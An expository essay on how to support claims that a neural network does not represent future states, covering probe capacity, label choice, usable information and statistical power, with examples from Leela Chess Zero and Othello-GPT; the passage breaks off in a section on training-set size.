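# Negative probing results about planning: what it takes to show that a network does not represent future states

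## What does it mean to say that a network does not represent future states?

A chess-playing neural network outputs one move at a time, and a language model outputs one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Either network might choose its output by rules of thumb about the present situation, or it might also compute something about what comes later, such as the opponent's reply or the end of the sentence, and use that to choose. The output alone often fits both accounts, so researchers examine the numbers inside the network. A common tool is the probe, a separate model trained to predict a chosen variable from those numbers while the network stays frozen. If a probe can predict a move that the network has not yet made, that is some evidence of lookahead. If the probe cannot, some researchers conclude that the network does not represent future states, but that conclusion needs much more support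 than one failed probe.

Claims that a network does not represent future states matter because arguments that an AI system is a tool and not an agent sometimes rest on its having no internal planning. The connection between planning and agency is open to dispute. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, holds that the ability to represent future outcomes may contribute to intentional agency but is not enough to establish it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents by action and adaptation to feedback, without reference to planning.

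### Hidden states and probes

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every position in the sequence, using the vectors from the layer below. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state, or activation, and the combination of layer and position is called a site. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that in a left-to-right language model, the hidden state at a position depends only on the text up to that position. Any information it contains about later words must therefore come from that text and from what the network learned in training.

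A position can also be a square on a chessboard. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the transformer inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. This transformer treats each of the board's 64 squares as a position and has 15 layers, so there are 960 sites to look at, each with a hidden state of 768 numbers. The full engine also runs an explicit search program over possible moves, but Jenner and colleagues studied only what the network does in a single pass, without that program.

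In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a network turns an input x into a hidden state f_l(x) at layer l, and a probe g predicts some property z from that hidden state. To train the probe, a researcher runs the frozen network on inputs for which z is known and saves the hidden states. She then fits g on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. The simplest probe is linear. For each possible value k of the property, it computes a score w_k · h + b_k, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h plus a constant, and it predicts the value with the highest score. More elaborate probes are small neural networks.

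A probe's accuracy depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network, and it means little without a baseline. Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low. The answer depends on how well a baseline does, such as the same kind of probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. A null result is a probing experiment in which the probe does no better, or not detectably better, than its baseline. A false null is a null result that occurs even though the network represents the target.

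### What a probe for the future has to predict

The lookahead target is the future variable that a probe has to predict. In the chess study, it was the move two turns ahead, which the player makes after the present move and the opponent's reply. The positions came from a public collection of chess puzzles, each with one winning first move and an annotated best line of play. Jenner and colleagues removed puzzles that a weaker version of the network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for those, and puzzles that Leela itself got wrong. This left 22,500 of the 900,000 puzzles.

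Their main probe predicted the square on which the later move lands. It compared the hidden state on the first move's landing square, t₁, with the hidden state on every candidate square y:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_{t₁} + c)

Training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe predicted the right square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the same network can process information about board states up to seven moves ahead, though this range varies greatly with the position.

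In text, the target may be the token three positions ahead or the word that will end the next line of a poem. Artificial tasks offer cleaner targets, such as the next junction on a path through a graph. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information the hidden states before the output share with those at later decisions, using path-finding problems and sequences from a formal grammar. The shared information fell quickly with distance on the grammar task, but on path-finding it stayed high and could peak beyond the next step. Failing to find lookahead on the grammar task would therefore be weak evidence that it is absent on path-finding.

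### Four claims

Someone who reports that a probe found nothing may mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. This probe failed at this site.
2. The target is not linearly readable at this site.
3. No part of the network makes the target readable.
4. The network does not plan.

None of them implies the next, as a toy case shows. Suppose a network solves mazes one step at a time. Every maze starts with a step up, and then the route turns left or right. Before the step up, the researcher records a hidden state of 1,000 numbers, from which a probe has to predict the turn.

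Suppose one of the 1,000 numbers is +1 when the turn is left and −1 when it is right, and the others are unrelated to the turn. A linear probe that put all its weight on that one number would always be right. But a probe trained on only twenty mazes has 1,000 weights with which to fit twenty answers, and countless settings of the weights fit all twenty while relying mostly on coincidences in the irrelevant numbers. A probe with such weights may do little better than chance on new mazes, even though the turn is linearly readable.

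Another version of the example replaces the informative number with two others, a and b, each of which is +1 or −1 equally often. The turn is left when their signs agree and right when they differ. Both a and b average zero among left-turning mazes and among right-turning mazes, so a linear probe trained in the usual way (logistic regression) gives even odds on every maze. No linear rule gets more than three of the four sign combinations right. But a probe that can multiply a by b is right every time, and a later layer of the network might do that multiplication and store the result as a single number. A target that a linear probe can't read at one site may therefore be readable at another site, or at the same site with a different probe.

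The last step, to "does not plan", fails for a different reason. A network can plan even if no probe can read the labelled target anywhere in it. Suppose that the left and right routes are always equally short, and that the researcher's labels come from a solver that breaks ties with a coin. The network may work out a complete route before it moves, but no probe can predict how the coin fell. Jenner and colleagues faced a similar problem in practice. They dropped the puzzles that Leela failed because, even if Leela had looked ahead along some other line of play, they would have had trouble showing it without knowing which line. A network might also plan using a quantity that nobody labelled, such as the distance to the exit.

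A network plans, in the sense used here, if what it computes about future states helps determine its present output. Probing measures whether information is available in a hidden state, not whether the network uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. To test for use, Jenner and colleagues replaced the hidden state on a single square with one from a slightly altered board. At layer 10, doing this on the landing square of the later move lowered the log odds of the correct present move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55. The case for lookahead in Leela therefore rests on this intervention as well as the probe, and a case against lookahead should also rest on more than a probe.

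### Why "absent" cannot mean "carries no information"

It is tempting to read a claim of absence as a claim about information: the future state is simply not in there. For many targets this cannot be right. A deterministic network computes the same hidden states whenever it receives the same input. Write h(x) for the hidden states that input x produces, and suppose that the input also fixes the target, so that z = F(x) for some function F. If no two inputs produce the same hidden states, then h has an inverse, and

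z = F(h⁻¹(h(x))).

A probe that could compute h⁻¹ and then F would never make a mistake, even if the network did nothing with future states.

The input often determines the target. The board in a chess puzzle determines the best line of play, and if a language model always outputs its most probable token, the prompt determines the entire continuation. If the model samples tokens at random, the hidden states can carry only the probabilities. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) assumes that no two sentences share a hidden state in BERT, an earlier language model, so the sentence can in principle be recovered from the hidden state. It follows that BERT's hidden states carry exactly as much information about any linguistic property T as the sentence S itself does: I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S)), where I is mutual information, the amount by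 which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) support that assumption with a proof for left-to-right transformers. They prove that, under mild conditions, different prompts give different hidden states at the last position, with probability one over the random starting weights, and that training preserves this. They also compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical. Their algorithm reconstructed all 100 test prompts exactly from the hidden states at every position of one layer in the language model GPT-2 Small. They conclude that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing".

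This is correct, but it doesn't support either side of a dispute about planning. A chess diagram on paper contains the information needed to work out the best line of play, just as Leela's hidden states do, and nobody thinks that the paper looks ahead. With enough capacity and data, a probe could recover the board from the hidden states and then work out the best line itself. The chess result shows that training has put the later move into a form that a fairly simple probe can read. The same kind of probe scores 92% on Leela and 15% on a randomly initialised copy, even though both networks receive the same board and the board determines the answer.

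The dispute, then, is over what is readable and in what form. Pimentel and colleagues similarly recommend that probing research turn to "ease of extraction", though they do not define it. Work on usable information tries to make the idea exact. The claim that "no part of the network makes the target readable" therefore needs to specify what kind of probe is used and how much data it learns from. Without those limits, the claim is false for almost any target that the input determines, including targets that the network does nothing to compute.

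### Detecting and failing to detect

One probe at one site can show that a target is readable, provided that controls rule out simpler explanations of its score. To show that the target is readable nowhere, a researcher has to cover every site and every form the target might take. Testing each of Leela's 960 sites separately would not be enough, because the successful probe combined hidden states from two squares.

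Researchers have not always respected this asymmetry. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema as saying that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Another paper in his collection, from 2017, adds that the property may be present but not in a useful form, which is closer to what a failed probe can support. Sion, who obtained a null result when probing a language model for paths it had not chosen, explicitly states the principle that failed detection constrains a particular instrument and population, and does not by itself show that the information is absent across the model.

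A null result can still count as evidence of absence. How much it counts depends on how well the experiment meets six requirements:

1. The probe has the capacity to read the target in the forms the network might plausibly use.
2. There are enough data to train the probe and to detect a signal of the size that matters (statistical power).
3. The search covers the layers and positions where the target could plausibly be.
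4. Controls and baselines establish what score would count as finding nothing.
5. Positive controls show that the same method finds a target where researchers know there is one.
6. The conclusion is no wider than the test.

Authors can meet the last of these without further experiments. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), which is not about planning, reports that no single probe beat a simple length-based rule at locating the step where a language model's reasoning fails. In the smaller of two models, the probe trained to locate that step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. The paper limits this finding to the probe designs, training labels, read site and two collections of model outputs it tested.

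## Was the probe able to read the information?

A probe can find a target only if some setting of its weights maps the hidden state to the right answer. The range of functions a probe can express is its capacity, which a researcher mostly fixes by choosing the type of probe before training. If that type is too simple for the way the network encodes the target, the probe will fail even if the rest of the experiment is done well.

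### Types of probe

A linear probe computes a score for each of k possible answers as Ah + b, where h is a hidden state of d values, A is a k × d matrix of weights, and b holds k constants. For a probe that predicts a chessboard square from one of Leela's hidden states, d is 768 and k is 64, so A has 64 × 768 = 49,152 weights and b has 64 constants.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) restricts a linear probe by writing its weight matrix A as a product LR of two thinner matrices. R reduces the hidden state to ℓ weighted sums, and L computes all the scores from those. This limits the rank of A to at most ℓ, so a rank-10 probe uses only ten numbers, whatever the size of the hidden state.

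A bilinear probe scores a pair of hidden states as h_jᵀAh_i. Each term multiplies an entry of one hidden state by an entry of the other, so the probe can detect a relation between the two. Jenner and colleagues' chess probe was bilinear, with UᵀV in place of A, so its rank could not exceed the number of rows in U and V.

In a multi-layer probe, the matrix W₁ turns the hidden state into H new numbers (the hidden units), a function g sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ computes the scores from the result. A second hidden layer repeats the first two steps. The counts below leave out the constants.

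| Probe | Scores | Number of weights | With d = 768 and k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Ah + b | kd | 49,152 |
| Linear, rank ℓ | LRh + b | ℓ(k + d) | 8,320 at rank 10 |
| Bilinear | h_jᵀAh_i + b | d² | 589,824 |
| Bilinear, rank ℓ | h_jᵀUᵀVh_i + b | 2ℓd | 15,360 at rank 10 |
| One hidden layer | W₂g(W₁h) | H(d + k) | 83,200 with 100 units |
| Two hidden layers | W₃g(W₂g(W₁h)) | H(d + H + k) | 93,200 with 100 units per layer |

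Training settings change what a probe learns within these limits. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off random inputs during training, and early stopping halts training after a set number of steps. Hewitt and Liang varied all three in probes of ELMo, an older language model, on two grammatical tasks. On the easier task, tagging each word's part of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3%. Shrinking that layer to 10 units lowered the second probe's score to 97.2%.

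The harder task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. Accuracy rose with the probe's capacity, from 89.0% for the bilinear probe to 92.3% with one hidden layer and 93.9% with two. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function cannot access some of the information about sentence structure in ELMo. Treating the bilinear score as a measure of how much of this information ELMo contains would therefore underestimate it.

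Regularisation, such as weight decay or dropout, can raise or lower a probe's accuracy. On the harder task, a weight decay of 0.1 lowered the one-hidden-layer probe's accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%, but moderate dropout raised it to 93.8% and also improved the other two probes. Regularisation can help because it stops a probe from relying on coincidences in its training data. Early stopping can undermine a negative claim, since a probe that stops training too soon may fail only because it is undertrained. A researcher who wants to show that a network does not represent future states should therefore choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on validation data.

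### Why a simple probe weakens a negative claim

The usual advice is to keep probes simple. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still warns that high accuracy may reflect the probe's own capacity to classify. Keeping probes simple is good advice for someone who claims that a network represents a target. A simple probe can do little computation of its own, so if it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the computation.

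The failure of a more expressive probe gives stronger evidence that the target is absent. A large enough multi-layer probe can compute any function that a linear probe can, so if the best possible multi-layer probe fails, the best linear probe must fail too. But the best linear probe can fail where a multi-layer probe would succeed. Simple probes are better suited to showing that the target is present, because they succeed less easily.

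In one of the mazes in the previous section, a linear probe failed because the target depended on whether two numbers had the same sign. A researcher's choice of labels can cause the same failure. Suppose the network steers a walker along north-south corridors. One number in the hidden state, a, is +1 when the walker faces north and −1 when it faces south. Another, b, is +1 when the planned turn at the next junction is left and −1 when it is right. But the researcher labels each maze by the compass direction of that turn, +1 for west and −1 for east. A left turn leads west for a walker facing north and east for a walker facing south, so the label is a × b.

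| Heading | Turn | a | b | Label | u₁ | u₂ | u₁ + u₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Left | +1 | +1 | +1 (west) | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| North | Right | +1 | −1 | −1 (east) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| South | Left | −1 | +1 | −1 (east) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| South | Right | −1 | −1 | +1 (west) | 0 | 2 | +1 |

A linear probe computes the score w₁a + w₂b + c, and logistic regression adjusts w₁, w₂ and c to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Suppose all three start at zero and the four combinations occur equally often in the training data. A small change to w₁ helps only if the average of a times the label, a × (a × b), is not zero. Since a × a is always 1, this is the average of b, which is zero. Similarly, changing w₂ helps only if the average of a is not zero, and changing c helps only if the average of a × b is not zero, but both averages are zero. Because the loss in logistic regression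 is convex (it has no separate valleys), no larger change helps either.

The trained probe is therefore no more accurate than chance, which is 50%. Training it on four million mazes instead of four doesn't change this. If the training sample is slightly uneven, the weights shift slightly from zero and a single probe may happen to get one or three of the four combinations right, but the average accuracy over many such samples is still 50%.

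A probe with two hidden units solves the problem. Let u₁ be a + b, or zero if that is negative, and let u₂ be −a − b, or zero if that is negative. The score u₁ + u₂ − 1 then has the sign of the label in all four rows, so the probe is 100% accurate. In practice, training may need a few extra units to find such a solution. A bilinear probe that received the same hidden state twice could also solve the problem with a single weight, the one on the product ab.

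The researcher could also have fixed the experiment by labelling the mazes "left" and "right". A linear probe could then have read b directly and made no mistakes. The network represented its next turn in a simple form, but the linear probe failed because the researcher's labels described that turn in different terms.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The network received only the moves, never the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

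To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each tile to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, compared with 26.7% on a randomly initialised copy of the network, so training seemed to have added little. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7% on the trained network, but only to 25.4% on the random copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a form that was "nonlinear in an essential way".

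The linear probe's result is about what one would expect if it could recognise empty tiles but not colours. Empty tiles make up 52.95% of the total. A probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be wrong on half of the remaining 47.05%, or about 23.5% of all tiles.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used linear probes on the same trained network but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", meaning the colour of the player about to move and the colour of the opponent. The error rate fell to 0.4%.

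| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The players alternate, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. The colour of an occupied tile is therefore the product of whether the disc is "mine" and whose turn it is, just as the compass direction was the product of turn and heading. A linear colour probe trained only on black's turns would have worked, because "mine" always means black on those turns.

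Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses the information their probe reads. They changed the network's representation of a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction to the hidden states, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout.

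If Li and colleagues had stopped at the linear probes, they would have reported a false null: that the network does not represent the board. This is evidence about probes rather than planning, since the board is a present state and the network learned from random games. But a future state could just as easily be stored relative to the player, the walker or the speaker, and researchers have to choose their probe's labels without knowing whether it is. A multi-layer probe may still find the information if they choose the wrong labels.

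### How strong should a probe be?

Researchers have disagreed about how expressive a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang favour restricted probes, since a sufficiently expressive one could learn any task from a hidden state that preserves the whole input. They also found that extra capacity can introduce mistakes. Their probe with one hidden layer often tagged a word like "Systems" in a company's name as a plural proper noun, apparently because it combined the final -s with other signs of a proper noun. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

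Pimentel and colleagues argue for the strongest probe available. They treat a probe as a way to estimate I(T; R), the mutual information between a target T and a hidden state R. Let H(T) be the uncertainty about the target before anyone looks at the hidden state, and let H_q(T | R) be the average log loss of a probe q, which measures how much uncertainty is left when the probe does the predicting. This loss is always at least as large as the uncertainty that really remains, H(T | R), because the probe's probabilities may be wrong. Therefore

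I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

A probe's score thus gives a lower bound on the information in the hidden state, but no upper bound. In the compass example, the label carries one bit of uncertainty. The linear probe's loss is also one bit, so it shows only that the hidden state contains at least zero bits about the label, which is true of any hidden state. The two-unit probe's loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, which shows that the hidden state contains nearly the whole bit. Because the better probe always gives the tighter estimate, Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe regardless of its complexity.

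Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that even strong probes can miss information that must be present. They compared hidden states from BERT with fastText vectors, which represent each word without its sentence, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. For every estimate, they trained 50 multi-layer probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. Under their assumptions, BERT's hidden states contain at least as much information about the tags as the word alone. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the estimate was lower for BERT than for fastText, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set.

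The disagreement about controls is smaller than it seems. Hewitt and Liang alter the labels and Pimentel and colleagues alter the hidden states, but *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two approaches are equivalent as long as the control is randomised. The disagreement about probe capacity is harder to resolve, and the right answer depends on which claim the researcher wants to make.

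To see why, suppose instead that the numbers a and b describe two gates in the maze, that the network has merely copied them from its input, and that the route to the exit goes west exactly when the gates match. The network has computed nothing about its route, but the two-unit probe still predicts the coming turn perfectly because it computes the turn from the gates. The probe's success therefore cannot distinguish this network from the one that had already computed the turn. But if a well-trained probe of this kind failed to predict the turn, the hidden state would contain neither the turn itself nor a pair of facts from which so small a probe could compute it.

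There is a good case for using strong probes to argue that a network does not represent something, but not for using unlimited ones, which would never return a null result for a target that the input determines.

### Stating what a null result is relative to

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to state the limit on the probe. Choose a family of predictors V, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach when it predicts Y from X, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information from X to Y is the difference:

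I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If the family V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a narrower family, it can be much smaller. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an opponent's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but someone who cannot break the code can use almost none of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about hidden states, which may hold a target in a highly nonlinear form and so have high total information about it but low usable information.

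In the compass example, the usable information about the label is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for probes with two hidden units. If a later layer stores the product of a and b, the usable information for linear probes rises from 0 bits to 1. Computation can never increase mutual information in this way, which is why usable information fits the question about planning better.

A careful statement of a null result might be that probes with one hidden layer of up to 128 units extract less than 0.05 bits about the next turn from a given site. This claim could be true, and another researcher could refute it by training a better probe of the same kind.

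That last possibility matters, because the definition refers to the best member of the family, and training might not find it. There is a statistical problem as well. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N examples differs from the true usable information by no more than

4R_N + 2B√(2 log(1/δ) / N).

Here B is a bound on the size of the log-probabilities, and R_N (the Rademacher complexity) measures how well the probe family can fit random noise in N examples. A richer family is less likely to be too simple to read the information, but it usually has a larger R_N, which loosens the guarantee unless the researcher collects more data.

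Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort of reading a target along with the final accuracy. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. In what they call online coding, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue. With K possible labels and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on, the total length is

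L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1),

where p_i is the probe that trained on the first i blocks. A target that a probe learns from few examples gets a short code.

This measure distinguished real part-of-speech tags from random ones in ELMo much more clearly than accuracy did. At one layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on tags that the experimenters had assigned to words at random. The code for the real tags took 96 kilobits, while the code for the random ones took 515.

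For a negative claim, description length helps distinguish a target that is hard to read from one that the probe cannot read at all. Suppose 10,000 mazes each have a one-bit compass label. The linear probe does not compress the labels, so the code stays at about 10,000 bits. If a two-layer probe needed 1,000 mazes to learn the rule, its code would be roughly 1,000 bits long.

Voita and Titov report that their measure, description length, was stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy was not. But all ten probes had one or two hidden layers with 50 to 1,000 units, so the result does not show that the measure is stable between linear and multi-layer probes. A long code also does not prove that the information is absent, because the saving in code length can fall far short of the mutual information between the representation and the labels, though it can never exceed it.

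### Reporting over a range of capacities

No single probe capacity is right, so it is sensible to try many and report all the results. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this for a positive claim in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. They trained probes to predict six features of a language model's response from its hidden states for the prompt, before it had produced any of the response. Two features were structural (the response's length and number of reasoning steps), two concerned content (which animal a story would feature and which multiple-choice answer the model would end on), and two concerned behaviour (whether an answer would be correct and whether the model's stance on a statement would match the facts).

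Every probe had one hidden layer, and Dong and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 1,024 units, doubling each time. They searched for the best combination of probe size and network layer, and also plotted performance against probe size. Performance levelled off at around 8 units for the behavioural features, 16 for the structural ones and 32 for content. No feature needed more than 128 units, and larger probes sometimes overfitted.

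A null result across a range of probe sizes would be far more convincing than one from a single probe. Someone who had tested only a four-unit probe on the choice of animal would have underestimated what was there, and with only a 1,024-unit probe they might have mistaken overfitting for absence. If performance stays at the baseline from 1 to 1,024 units, neither too few units nor overfitting is a very plausible explanation. A linear probe should be reported as well, because the one-unit probe passes only a single number to the output, while a linear probe for four animals can use several.

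Comparing only two types of probe takes less work but shows less. Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, trained linear probes and probes with one hidden layer to predict a language model's later moves in Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking coloured blocks. Both types showed the same trends across layers. However, with only 400 samples to divide between training and testing, the probes with a hidden layer had little chance to do better than the linear ones.

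*Refit the Probe* (2026) tests an actual negative result by comparing its linear probes with a probe that has one hidden layer. The richer probe did slightly better where the linear probes had scored well, for instance 0.969 against 0.961 at one layer of a transformer. It did no better, and generally worse, where they had scored badly, with 0.525 against 0.560 at one layer and 0.517 against 0.572 at the next. The paper concludes that the contrast between good and bad scores does not come from the restriction to linear probes.

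This is good evidence, particularly because the same type of probe worked well elsewhere in the study. Still, a large enough multi-layer probe can match any linear probe, so if it scores lower than a linear one, training did not find the best function it could compute. The lower scores therefore don't fully rule out a nonlinear signal that better training would have found.

Sion's null result on the paths a language model did not choose comes only from low-rank bilinear probes. The paper acknowledges that such a probe might succeed on a known target and still miss some forms the unchosen path could take. Training multi-layer probes of several sizes on the same hidden states would test whether the result depends on the type of probe.

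## Were there enough data to detect a signal?

Even a probe with the capacity to read the target will fail if the researcher has too few examples. The probe never learns the signal if there are too few training examples to set its weights. If there are too few held-out test examples, the estimate of its accuracy is too noisy to distinguish a real gain from luck. Extra examples of one kind do not make up for a shortage of the other, so a null result needs enough of both.

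### How many test items?

Suppose a probe predicts whether a maze route will turn left or right, and guessing is right half the time. If the probe's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n independent mazes has a standard error (the standard deviation across test sets) of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 mazes and p = 0.5, this is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A test of this size therefore can't reliably distinguish a probe that has learned nothing from one with a true accuracy of 55%.

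To avoid mistaking luck for a signal, the researcher reports a signal only when the probe scores more than 1.96 standard errors above chance. A guessing probe would score that high only 2.5% of the time. This is a one-sided test with α = 0.025 and z_α = 1.96.

How often she misses a real signal depends on δ, the probe's true gain over chance. Suppose she wants to detect that gain 80% of the time, which is a statistical power of 80%. A normally distributed score falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its own average 20% of the time, so the true accuracy has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold (z_β = 0.84). The gain therefore has to cover both distances:

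δ = (z_α + z_β) √(p(1 − p)/n).

Solving for n gives

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² p(1 − p)/δ².

With p = 0.5, the top of this fraction is 2.8² × 0.25 = 1.96.

| True accuracy | Gain over chance | Independent test items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 784 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,900 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many items. With n items, the researcher can reliably detect a gain of about 1.4/√n, which is 14 percentage points for 100 items and 4.4 for 1,000. With 100 mazes, she would miss a ten-point gain about half the time. If she tests many sites, she also needs a stricter threshold, and therefore more items.

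The formula can badly underestimate the number of positions needed when chance accuracy is low. A random guess among the 64 squares of a chessboard is right 1.6% of the time. For detecting a gain of five points, the formula gives a sample size of only 48 positions, but an exact binomial calculation gives a power of 39% at that size, and the researcher actually needs about 100. The power is low partly because the results of a probe with 6.6% accuracy have four times the variance of a guesser's results. Also, the number of correct answers has to be whole, so she must require at least four out of 48 to keep the false alarm rate below 2.5%.

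*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) suggests a more general method, estimating power by simulation. The researcher assumes an effect, such as a probe that is right 6.6% of the time, and generates thousands of artificial datasets of the planned size. She then runs her planned test on each one. The proportion of datasets that give a significant result in the right direction is the estimated power. Since nobody knows the true effect in advance, the paper recommends repeating the calculation for a range of assumed effects.

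A probe is often compared with another predictor, such as a probe that receives only the input text, rather than with a known chance level. If both are tested on the same items, only the items that exactly one of them gets right can show which is better. McNemar's test counts the items that only the first gets right (a) and those that only the second gets right (b), and checks whether (a − b)²/(a + b) is larger than luck would explain. In an example from Card and colleagues, two models agree on 90% of items, one alone is right on 6%, and the other alone is right on 4%. Simulation gives a power of about 0.25 with 500 test items and nearly 0.80 with 2,000.

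*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the earlier formula also works here if the variance of the difference between the two scores on each item replaces p(1 − p). That variance is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996, so n ≈ 7.84 × 0.0996/0.0004, or about 1,950, which agrees well with the simulation. Software for language-model evaluations, such as *evalci* (2026), offers both the formula and the simulation.

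If a paper reports a null result but not its statistical power, there is little reason to assume the power was adequate. Card and colleagues estimated that a popular language benchmark with 1,725 test items could reliably detect only improvements of 1.62 points or more. The papers that claimed an improvement on that benchmark reported an average gain of 0.63 points.

Accuracy also discards information, since a correct answer counts the same whether the probe gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) analyses the use of a classifier's accuracy to test whether two groups of data have different averages. For Gaussian data with a known covariance, the power of this test improves with sample size at the best possible rate, but it may still be lower than the best test's by a constant factor. The paper notes that this difference may matter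 when samples are small and the data have many dimensions, as they often do in probing.

### Test items that come in groups

All these counts assume that the items are independent. In practice, a researcher may take fifty positions from one text or ten from one chess game, and a probe that fails on one of them is likely to fail on the others. Suppose there are m items in each group, and the results on any two items from the same group have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the group's total score is then m × p(1 − p) from the items themselves plus m(m − 1)ρ × p(1 − p) from the pairs. This is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent items, so n items are worth only

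n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

A test set of 100 texts with 50 positions each has 5,000 items, which would be enough to detect a gain of two points if the items were independent. But if the correlation ρ between items from the same text is 0.1, the effective number of items is 5,000/5.9, or about 850, and the smallest gain the test can reliably detect is nearly five points. To detect a smaller gain, the researcher needs more texts. Taking more positions from the same texts barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 100/ρ, which is 1,000 in this case.

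Miller measured how much grouping matters in ordinary tests of language models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error was 3.05 times as large when the calculation allowed for the grouping as when it treated every question as independent. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, DROP was about as precise as a test with 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 for a set of 250 mathematics problems that each appear in ten languages, and 1.10 for another reading test with three or four questions per passage. Because the ratio varies this much between tests, the size of the correction has to be estimated from the data.

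Probes of general text are especially prone to this problem because a single passage can supply hundreds of positions. A simple precaution is to resample whole groups when calculating the uncertainty. Sion did this in the study of unchosen paths, where each family contained sixteen variants of the same artificial environment. Sion also set in advance minimum numbers of test pairs and families, below which the result would count as insufficient.

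### How many training examples?

An idealised case shows how strongly the amount of training data needed depends on the size of the hidden state. Suppose the hidden states before left turns and those before right turns form two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, with centres a distance Δ apart. Each cloud has identity covariance, so the d coordinates vary independently, each with variance 1.

The best possible probe projects each hidden state onto the line between the two centres and classifies it by which side of the midpoint it falls on. Each centre is Δ/2 from the midpoint, so the probe is right with probability Φ(Δ/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For Δ = 1, the probe's accuracy is 0.69.

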